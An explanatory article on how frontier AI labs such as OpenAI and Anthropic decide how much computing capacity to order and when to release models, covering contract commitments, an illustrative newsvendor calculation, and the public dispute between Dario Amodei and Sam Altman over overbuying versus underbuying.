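# How frontier AI developers compete on deployment pace and infrastructure commitments

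## What AI labs promise to buy, and why they must decide early

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, staff and investors. This competition most affects how soon they release new models and how much computing capacity they order years before anyone knows how much customers will want. Some executives publicly accuse rivals of reckless spending, while others accuse them of buying too little capacity or holding models back too long.

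Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that five companies probably have the most computing capacity for this work: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its lab Google DeepMind; Meta, through Meta Superintelligence Labs; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Google and Meta own most of their chips but also use them for their other businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the data centres.

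Rivals are therefore often each other's suppliers. Google sells capacity to Anthropic and owns part of the company, and in 2026 xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. The ordering problem is most serious for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company like Google can use spare chips for search or cloud customers, while the two younger labs have to pay for theirs out of AI revenue or investors' money.

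### What the compute is for

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Training produces a model and can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Research also uses compute, because staff must test ideas, most of which never reach a product.

The compute needed for inference grows with use in a way that it did not for older internet services. In Scientific American's interview *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, said that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Larger models also need more compute for each answer. Heim prefers to classify compute by whether it goes to research and development or to serving customers, and he cited reports that about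 60 percent went to research and development.

Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of that went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which is consistent with Downing's report. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is more than the entire compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.

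The split between serving and research affects how much capacity a lab orders. A lab that has bought too much serving capacity can give some of it to researchers, and one that has bought too little can take chips away from them, but both moves have drawbacks.

### From a trained model to a public release

There is no clear moment when a model is finished. A developer first trains a network on a very large amount of text, code and images, then trains it further on worked examples, graded tasks and feedback so that it follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses some requests. The developer usually keeps adjusting the model even once it is a candidate for release.

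A lab's staff normally get a candidate model first. They use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes for weeks or months, so the lab can benefit from a model that nobody outside has seen. Meanwhile, other staff test its general ability and check it for faults, such as deceiving its users, and for dangerous skills, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

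Most leading developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2026, the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

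Outside testers, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may also get access for as long as the developer allows. Many models then go to a limited group of customers before general release, when anyone can use them through an app, a cloud platform or a programming interface. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and cannot withdraw them afterwards.

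The stages overlap, and the developer mostly decides how long each one lasts. Competitive pressure and chip shortages can therefore both affect the timing. A lab without enough chips to serve a new model has to delay it, limit it or charge more. In March 2026, heavy users of Claude reported hitting five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Heim thought companies would, for the time being, rather ration usage this way than raise prices.

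### Why the order comes before the demand

A data centre needs land, permits, a building, a power supply and chips, and each involves a separate wait. Suppliers have reasons not to expand quickly. Heim said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, wants customers before it builds a factory because it cannot afford to leave one partly idle. After a decade of flat sales, gas turbine makers are just as wary of sudden large orders. Memory chips are also in short supply, and only a few companies can build the plants that produce them.

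Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to a trade newsletter's reading of the company's prospectus (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It also has a conditional order for Google's AI chips (TPUs) for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and some of its arrangements for power and buildings have initial terms of 20 years.

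To keep some flexibility, the company commits to buildings first and delays the larger purchase, the chips, until the space is nearly ready. It can then buy the best chips available at the time. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the company must still pay rent and honor its power contract regardless of demand.

AI developers can buy compute late, but they pay more for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and that this was a main reason why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A late buyer also needs a data centre that already exists and an owner willing to part with the capacity. SpaceX's Colossus 1 met both conditions,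 so Anthropic could start using it in May and June 2026, within weeks of the deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month.

Meanwhile, demand has moved faster than the ordering cycle. The usual measure of demand is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Bye, 2026) traced OpenAI's run rate from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. To match that growth with an order placed in early 2025 for delivery in mid-2026, Anthropic would have had to foresee a roughly sixtyfold rise.

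Such growth can also stop. About 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn noted that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, far less than it had promised to pay its suppliers.

### Four quantities that news reports confuse

An announced plan is a target that the company can drop without owing anyone money. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it meant to have 30 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2030, according to 龙's article *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The industry measures data centres in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

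A signed commitment is a contract to buy or rent capacity in future years, and how binding it is depends on its terms. Anthropic's signed purchases and leases totaled $900.9 billion in the amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

A company's yearly spending on compute is far smaller than the total it has promised to spend. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's annualised spending was close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026; in all of 2023 it was $433 million. He estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year while Anthropic's quadruples.

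Only capacity in operation runs models today. Measuring it in electrical power can understate growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | 30 GW by 2030 (April 2026); about $750bn of compute spending by 2030 (August 2026). 龙 | $180bn on rented servers by 2029 (December 2025), since overtaken. 龙 |
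| Signed commitments | No total on the same basis | $900.9bn, running to 2045 (10 November 2026). EconoTimes |
| Yearly spending | $50bn expected for 2026 (company testimony, reported May 2026). Epoch AI | Close to $40bn, annualised from the third quarter of 2026. You |
| Capacity in operation | 1.9 GW (end of 2025); outside forecasts of 5–6 GW for the end of 2026. Epoch AI | About 1.4 GW (end of 2025); the same outside forecasts for the end of 2026. Epoch AI |

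The figures differ in reliability. Anthropic's commitments come from a document for which it is legally answerable to investors, while OpenAI's plans come from private statements to investors. The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic is an estimate from an internal memo by its rival OpenAI, though Epoch AI found it broadly consistent with other evidence.

Comparing figures from different rows can easily mislead. The Wallstreetcn article concluded that Anthropic trailed OpenAI in capacity because it compared Anthropic's signed contracts for at least 14.8 GW with OpenAI's goal of 30 GW. The outside forecasts had the two companies about level in operating capacity by the end of 2026.

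### How much has Anthropic promised?

Published totals for Anthropic's purchase commitments alone ranged from about $517 billion in September 2026 to about $800 billion in October, before the company supplied its own. One of the higher totals is higher largely because it includes conditional contracts, which may never take full effect.

The Information, a news outlet, reached the September count of $517 billion by adding up public statements and earlier reports. In October, Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud contracts in the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. His count rose to as much as $750 billion when he included deals to lease chips. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had broken down the same $750 billion from an earlier draft and listed up to $150 billion of it as still in negotiation.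 That matches the conditional TPU order, an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion in the S-1. So up to $150 billion of the $233 billion difference between the September and October counts was conditional. The comparison is rough because the September count already included some Google-designed chips.

Anthropic left its own total blank in the S-1 of 26 October. It gave a figure of $895.4 billion a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the table of obligations omits the conditional TPU order. If the total omits it too, as seems likely, conditional contracts explain none of the gap between $517 billion and $900.9 billion, and adding the order would bring the total above $1 trillion.

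The larger total mostly reflects more deals and a more complete count. Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion six months later. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion over the same period, and agreements after June added about $245 billion more. Global Data Center Hub warned that these sums overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. The SpaceX arrangement alone grew from nearly $45 billion in May to as much as $120.5 billion by October.

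Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, got a lower total by adding the conditional order to $417 billion of other deals. She dated those deals to 31 December 2025, which cannot be right because Anthropic had signed so little by then.

Even an unconditional contract can sometimes be cancelled. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion under take-or-pay contracts, which require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceX agreements are much less binding. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that either side can end them on 90 days' notice after the first few months.

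The payments also stretch over almost two decades. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. The payments average roughly $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, about three times what Anthropic spends now. After that, they fall to about $30 billion a year until 2045.

### A worked example: how much to order

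Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any actual company.

Suppose demand for a lab's services next year is equally likely to be anywhere from $20 billion to $50 billion. Capacity costs 50 cents for each dollar of sales it can serve, and the lab must order it now. Let K be the sales that the ordered capacity can serve, and F(K) the probability that demand is K or less.

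Consider one more dollar of capacity. If demand is above K, the lab sells a dollar's worth of service that it would otherwise have turned away, and gains 50 cents after paying for the capacity. This is Cu, the cost of being one unit short. If demand is at or below K, the extra capacity stands idle and the lab has lost the 50 cents it paid. This is Co, the cost of having one unit too many. The lab should keep adding capacity until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

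(1 − F(K)) × Cu = F(K) × Co, which gives F(K) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

With both costs at 50 cents, F(K) is one half. The lab should order for the middle of the range, $35 billion of sales.

Now suppose that customers who are turned away go to a rival and some don't come back, so that each dollar of unmet demand also costs 50 cents of future business. Cu doubles to one dollar, F(K) becomes two thirds, and the best order rises by $5 billion to $40 billion. The increase is due entirely to rivalry, since expectations of demand haven't changed.

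A lab that orders for the top of the range pays $25 billion for capacity. If demand is only $20 billion, it loses $5 billion. If it had ordered enough capacity for $35 billion of demand, it would have made a $2.5 billion profit in the same year, and if it had ordered for $40 billion, it would have broken even.

Expected profit varies much less with the size of the order than profit in a bad year does. Leaving future business aside, expected profit is $13.75 billion on a $35 billion order, $13.3 billion on a $40 billion order and $10 billion on a $50 billion order. Two sensible companies could therefore order quite different amounts, each giving up little expected profit, and face very different risks.

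The answer depends heavily on the cost of capacity. Fifty cents is close to what Anthropic spends on all its compute per dollar of revenue, which was 55 cents in the first half of 2026 and 58 cents in the third quarter. But most of that spending is on research, and serving customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half. If capacity cost that little, the formula would give an order of $45.5 billion, even assuming no loss of future business.

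The example leaves out a good deal. It treats spare capacity as worthless, but a real lab can use it for research or perhaps sublet it. A real lab that runs short can rent at a premium, as Anthropic did, or raise its prices. It does not know the range of possible demand, let alone the odds within it, and its own demand depends on what its rivals build and release. It also signs contracts that last many years. If a lab had taken the $50 billion order on a five-year contract and its sales had stayed at $20 billion, it would lose $25 billion.

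The example's most important omission is bankruptcy. Under the formula, a loss of $5 billion is five times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, which is reasonable while the lab can pay. A lab that can't pay may go bankrupt and lose all its future profit, so the true cost of the last idle unit is far above 50 cents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that his company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected. In the example, the 10th percentile is an order for $23 billion, and the formula gives that order only if a unit too many costs nine times as much as a unit too few.

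## The case that some labs have promised too much

Amodei described his 10th-percentile rule on 3 December 2025 in an interview at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. When the interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked whether the industry was in a bubble, Amodei said he felt confident about the technology but worried about the economics, because a company that got the timing slightly wrong could end up in serious trouble even if AI did everything its makers promised. He accused other AI companies of taking reckless risks, saying, "There are some players who are YOLOing" (slang from "you only live once"). The journalist Alex Heath, who was at the summit, quoted the exchange in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, and the recording is available as a podcast, DealBook Summit's *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble ‘Concerns’*.

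Amodei named no company. When Sorkin pressed him, he replied, "That's a question I'm not going to answer," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. Listeners had good reasons to think of OpenAI. He and Sorkin had just discussed the spending plans of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei also said that Anthropic doesn't "have to do any code reds", two days after The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red" and moved staff onto improving ChatGPT. The day before the conversation, Fortune had put OpenAI's infrastructure deals at more than $1 trillion.

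Dario Amodei made the argument at greater length, but narrowed the accusation, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some rivals, but that by "responsible" he had meant careful planning, not a smaller total. He had the impression that some companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. The Decoder again took him to mean OpenAI.

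Amodei offered no evidence about how any rival makes its plans, and he isn't a neutral observer. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for investors and customers, and Sources noted on the day of the DealBook interview that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare for a stock market listing. His reasoning about the risk is easier to check because he gave numbers.

### The cone of uncertainty

Amodei and his colleagues call the range of revenue a lab might earn the "cone of uncertainty", and it widens the further ahead the lab looks. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to a rate of $8 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025. At DealBook, Amodei said he did not know whether the next year's figure would be $20 billion or $50 billion.

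The range is so wide because growth compounds. Revenue that grows 15 percent a month multiplies by about 29 in two years, while revenue that grows 20 percent a month multiplies by about 80. Nobody can forecast monthly growth precisely enough to know which of those rates to expect. Yet labs order compute one to two years ahead, so at the end of 2025 they had to decide how much they wanted for 2027. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes Amodei calling this a "real dilemma".

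Amodei worked through an example for Patel. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of annualised revenue at the start of 2026 and expects tenfold growth to continue. Revenue would reach $100 billion after twelve months and $1 trillion after twenty-four, and the lab might order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. In his example such contracts run for about five years, so the lab would be committing to $5 trillion. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, Amodei said, no hedge on earth could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year, or if the tenfold growth came one year late.

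In this example the lab spends all its expected revenue on compute, so any shortfall produces a loss. Later in the interview, Amodei gave an example with a lower ratio of compute spending to revenue, in which a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it for training, and earns $150 billion by serving customers with the other half. At that ratio, a lab that expects $1 trillion of revenue would order about $667 billion of compute. The table compares the two orders at annual rates, ignoring all other costs.

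| Revenue growth in 2026 and 2027 | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Left after $1,000bn of compute | Left after $667bn of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as planned | $1,000bn | $0 | $333bn |
| About ninefold a year | $800bn | −$200bn | $133bn |
| Fivefold a year | $250bn | −$750bn | −$417bn |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100bn | −$900bn | −$567bn |

With the better margin of one third, the lab comfortably survives the $800 billion case, since it breaks even as long as revenue grows a little more than eightfold a year. But that margin doesn't protect it against fivefold growth or a year's delay, so most of Amodei's conclusion holds. The delay is perhaps more surprising, because revenue would still reach the planned level, just twelve months late. To last until then, the lab would have to raise more than half a trillion dollars from investors who had just seen its forecast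 fail.

No lab had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, so the example does not show that any real company had bought too much. Amodei gave a more relevant figure at DealBook, where he said a company can overextend itself if its deals require it to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with a run rate of more than $20 billion. From $20 billion, it would need to grow about 3.2-fold a year to reach $200 billion by the end of 2027, or 2.2-fold a year to reach it by the end of 2028. Those rates are demanding for a company of that size, but they are far below the tenfold growth Anthropic had just recorded, and OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. The $200 billion figure is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears.

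Reports also differ on what Amodei thinks a gigawatt of capacity costs. Sources reported him saying at DealBook that a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $10 billion to build over five years. The transcript of his interview with Patel gives $10 billion to $15 billion a year, or $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. The yearly figure is much more plausible. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, later gave the same interviewer a rental cost of roughly $10 billion a gigawatt. In one deal for Anthropic, investors lent $34.5 billion for little more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which would be impossible to explain if the whole data centre cost $10 billion.

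### Suppliers that pay their own customers

In some of the largest deals, a chip company invests in a lab or lends to it, and the lab spends the money on that company's chips. Critics call these deals circular. Amodei defended the basic arrangement at DealBook, saying that a young company can't pay for a gigawatt up front, so the supplier puts in money early and the lab pays its share as revenue grows. He acknowledged that Anthropic had made such deals, though "not at the same scale as some other players". He objected to making more and more of these deals until the payments depend on extraordinary growth.

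OpenAI's commitments added up quickly in autumn 2025. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, the venture capitalist David Cahn listed three of its deals. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would invest $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt of new data centres, up to 10 GW. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, would supply 6 GW and give OpenAI the right to acquire up to a tenth of AMD's shares. Broadcom, which designs custom chips, would build another 10 GW.

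At Amodei's yearly price, running all 26 GW at once would cost between $260 billion and $390 billion a year. Nvidia's $10 billion for each gigawatt would cover the first year at most, and OpenAI would have to raise the rest of the money. The total is only a rough guide to what OpenAI owes, because the capacity was to arrive in stages and announced capacity isn't necessarily under contract. More than two months after Nvidia announced its investment, its finance chief told investors that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no definitive agreement.

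Cahn regards these deals as vendor financing, a kind of discount that chip companies offer to stimulate sales. Chipmakers that invest in their customers also now share the risk that demand will fall short, which the large cloud companies previously bore. If a customer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and the future orders.

Chip sales are normally evidence of demand for compute, but they are poor evidence when the seller has supplied the money. *The $750 Billion Loop*, from the newsletter siliconsandstudio, calls the demand signal "contaminated" and advises investors to subtract sales that the supplier paid for. It reports that Nvidia was arranging more than $750 billion of such deals, including talks on guaranteeing up to $250 billion of OpenAI's data centre debt. Those amounts are less certain than the argument, because talks can fail. The argument does not apply to what users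 pay OpenAI or Anthropic, so that revenue remains a sound test of whether the labs can meet their bills.

Anthropic relies on supplier support too. According to Epoch AI, the $34.5 billion loan comes from investors led by Apollo-managed funds and goes to a separate company that owns the chips. Anthropic leases the chips, and its rent repays the loan. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, supports the debt if Anthropic defaults. Amodei said this sort of deal was fine in principle, but this one is large. Anthropic's total commitments are also large. The payments due from late 2027 to 2030 average about $117 billion a year, which is well below the $200 billion he warned about but on the same scale.

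### What financial analysts add

Some investors and analysts have made a case that doesn't depend on Amodei's opinion of his competitors and is based partly on how long chips remain valuable. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. If a cloud company buys $30 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $5 billion a year. If the chips are useful for only three years, the cost should be $10 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its annual profit by $5 billion.

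Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, replied that such fears were overstated, partly because the software released with new chips often improves older ones too, including Nvidia's A100, which was then five years old.

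The dispute matters most to companies that own chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent theirs, face much the same risk when they sign long contracts. If newer chips make computing much cheaper, a lab with a five-year contract keeps paying the old price while a competitor that signed later serves its customers for less. Anthropic secures buildings first and chooses chips later, which reduces this risk, at least until it orders the chips.

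Debt is the other part of the case. A lab's promise to rent capacity lets its supplier borrow money to build that capacity, and the supplier must repay the loan on a fixed schedule. Investors were already worried about this when Amodei spoke. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, had borrowed heavily, and a measure of the risk on its debt reached a three-year high in November 2025. *Mind The GAAP* (DSHR, 2025) quotes a news report that Morgan Stanley expected the measure to rise further, citing Oracle's funding gap and the danger that its equipment would become obsolete.

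This version of the case is stronger than Amodei's because even a lab that plans carefully can be in danger. Its forecast may rely on demand figures that supplier money has inflated, or on rental prices that new chips will soon undercut, and its suppliers' lenders will expect payment whether or not the forecast was reasonable. However, the evidence from late 2025 includes nervous lenders and disputed accounts but no default.

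### How Anthropic says it decides

Amodei's alternative is to limit compute purchases to what Anthropic could pay for in a bad year. At DealBook, according to the fuller quotation in The Decoder, he said the company wants to be confident it can pay for its compute "even in the 10th percentile" scenario. This allows a much larger order than buying only what customers would use in such a year.

In the newsvendor example, demand at the 10th percentile was $23 billion of sales, and capacity cost 50 cents for each dollar of sales. A lab that earns $23 billion can pay for $23 billion of compute, enough to serve $46 billion of demand. So the rule would permit an order close to the top of the $20 billion to $50 billion range. If capacity cost 80 cents per dollar of sales, the limit would fall to about $29 billion. This is why Amodei said that Anthropic's margins determine how much room for error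 it has.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described how the company plans its compute purchases on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 2026). According to the machine transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic estimates customer demand and the compute it needs to keep its models competitive, considers a range of scenarios over one to two years, and works backwards from them to decide how much to order. Rao said the company aims "towards the top end" of the range. If the 10th percentile sets the limit and the company then buys as much as the limit allows, this is compatible with planning for the 10th percentile, even though it sounds like the opposite. The two statements also came five months apart, while the business was growing very fast.

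Rao emphasized flexibility. Anthropic negotiates flexible terms where it can, and it has spent years making its software run on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips so that it can move work between them. It can also move compute between research, its own staff and customers. Its staff alone use capacity that could serve billions of dollars of revenue. But the company won't cut compute for model development below a certain minimum, so some customers go without in a shortage.

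Amodei openly accepts that downside. He told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough capacity for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for another full year of tenfold growth. Dylan Patel called this very conservative, and Anthropic later ran short.

Amodei also says that businesses are less fickle than consumers and bring better margins, so Anthropic can rely on its revenue more than a company like OpenAI can. The claim about margins is plausible, because Anthropic spends little of its revenue on serving customers. The claim about reliability is harder to accept, because so many of those businesses can leave at short notice. Anthropic's revenue has also been hard to predict. In August 2025 it told investors that it might bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, and by the end of July 2026 its run rate was reportedly $65 billion. Anthropic underestimated its growth that time, but it could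 also overestimate it.

### If powerful AI is close, why not buy more?

Amodei expects that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI systems that each match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner. He told Patel that he was 90 percent confident this would happen within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. Patel asked why a company that expects this would not buy every chip it could, since work of that quality would be worth trillions of dollars a year.

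Amodei answered that revenue lags behind capability. Even if a model could invent cures for every disease, people would still have to test the drugs, manufacture them and get them approved. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, even in an emergency. Large companies are slower than small ones to adopt even a simple coding tool, because their lawyers and security staff must approve it first. He thought trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, and could just about imagine a delay of five. A lab has to start paying for compute when the data centre opens, so it could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt while it waited for customers.

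Patel countered that if existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own. He added that they could work on AI research inside the lab, where no customer has to approve anything. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns because each doubling of compute brings a similar improvement, so the last dollar of a very large budget buys much less than the first. He doubted that a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion a year of compute than from $300 billion. This answers only part of the objection, since AI researchers as good as he predicts might well improve those returns. But better research helps pay a lab's bills only if it leads to sales or persuades investors to provide more money, and Amodei's argument assumes that investors would not wait indefinitely.

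He also pointed out that the industry's building plans match his forecast. He estimated that the industry would add 10 to 15 GW in 2026 and that annual additions would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 GW in 2029. At his price per gigawatt, 300 GW would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The industry as a whole is therefore spending as if he were right about the technology, and his caution is about how much a single company should commit to spend.

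Patel said the position would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected that and said he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030. He also asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute instead of $300 billion would bring a substantial gain. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. That is a reason for restraint only if the competitor goes bankrupt before the extra compute gives it a lead that Anthropic can't close.

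## The case that buying too little is the greater danger

Sam Altman had been defending OpenAI's purchases for a month when Amodei accused unnamed companies of recklessness. In an interview posted by the podcast BG2 on 31 October 2025, host Brad Gerstner, an OpenAI shareholder, asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion. He then told Gerstner, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer" (Fortune, 2025).

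Altman's reason, according to Ma (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, was that OpenAI was taking "a forward bet" that its revenue would keep growing steeply. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029, Altman answered, "How about '27?" Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and another guest on the podcast, said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen. Nadella had an interest in saying so, because Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI.

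Gerstner's two numbers cover different periods. OpenAI planned to spend the $1.4 trillion over about eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, which was still more than thirteen times its reported revenue. OpenAI expected a $20 billion revenue run rate at the end of 2025 and would have to increase it about 54 percent a year to reach $175 billion by the end of 2030. That is much slower than it was growing at the time, but payments start well before 2030, and the company has other costs.

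### Altman's post of 6 November

Six days later, Altman made the case more fully in a post on X. Malay Mail's *OpenAI faces scrutiny as Sam Altman defends US$1.4t AI spending plans* reports his forecast that revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Part of that would come from unreleased products, including consumer devices, robots and tools for scientific discovery. OpenAI might also sell computing capacity to other companies as an "AI cloud", and could raise more equity or debt.

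Altman defended ordering so early by arguing that large data centres take years to build and that demand already exceeded supply. He called the risk of too little computing power "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much" (quoted in CIOL, 2025). He pointed to the usage limits OpenAI and its competitors had imposed and to features they had delayed because they lacked chips.

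That evidence better supports Altman's claim that a shortage is "more likely" than his claim that it is "more significant". Usage limits show that OpenAI was short of compute in November 2025, but they are weak evidence about which mistake would do more harm. Running short loses a lab sales, but buying far too much can bankrupt it. Altman could reply that a shortage may also be fatal to a company that depends on investors, because they may stop funding it if its models fall behind. He did not say in his post how large either loss would be.

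The AI cloud is the defence's most direct answer to Amodei, because a lab that can resell spare capacity loses less by ordering too much. But resale protects OpenAI much better against losing market share than against a general slump. If customers leave OpenAI for a competitor, that competitor needs chips and will probably pay well for them. xAI found such a buyer when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If demand for AI falls short of what the whole industry expected, every lab has capacity to sell at the same time and the price collapses.

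Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, later claimed that the purchases had been an excellent investment. 赵's *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？* reports that in September 2026 she said computing equipment she had bought a year earlier would now sell for three to five times what she had paid. She compared the spending to building railways and said her team was already planning for 2030 to 2035. OpenAI has a strong interest in advertising the resale figure, however, and the figure reflects prices during a shortage, when the company would have the least reason to sell.

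Altman accepted that the bet could fail. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote on 6 November, adding that other companies would carry on serving customers.

### The dispute over a government backstop

The day before, Friar had told a Wall Street Journal technology conference that the US government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar answered, "Exactly." A backstop is a third party's promise to cover some of the payments if a borrower defaults. Lenders charge less interest, and may lend more, when someone safer than the borrower guarantees the debt. If the government makes that promise, taxpayers bear part of the loss when the borrower defaults.

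She retracted the remark that night. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her post saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Altman opened his own post by denying that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

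Altman made an exception for chip factories. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees to support their construction in the United States, though it "did not formally apply", according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. He also thought governments might build and own computing capacity and keep the profits.

OpenAI had asked for public money less than two weeks earlier. In a letter of 27 October, it urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to extend a 35 percent tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to AI servers and data centres. It also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for companies that make transformers and other parts for the electricity grid. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) pointed out that these subsidies would help OpenAI indirectly, without the government underwriting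 its data centres.

Altman's denial was therefore compatible with the letter but not with what Friar had first said. He rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, and the letter contained no request for them. A guarantee pays out only when a borrower fails, while a tax credit lowers the cost of a data centre whether or not its owner succeeds. If taxpayers have already paid a third of the cost of the servers, "we should fail" implies more market discipline than OpenAI would face.

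In a letter to Altman dated 28 January 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits and socializing losses" (Warren, 2026). She noted that his post had not rejected guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would benefit. She also argued that OpenAI's finances looked healthier than they were because partners such as Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had taken on debt to build its data centres. She put the borrowing for those projects at almost $100 billion.

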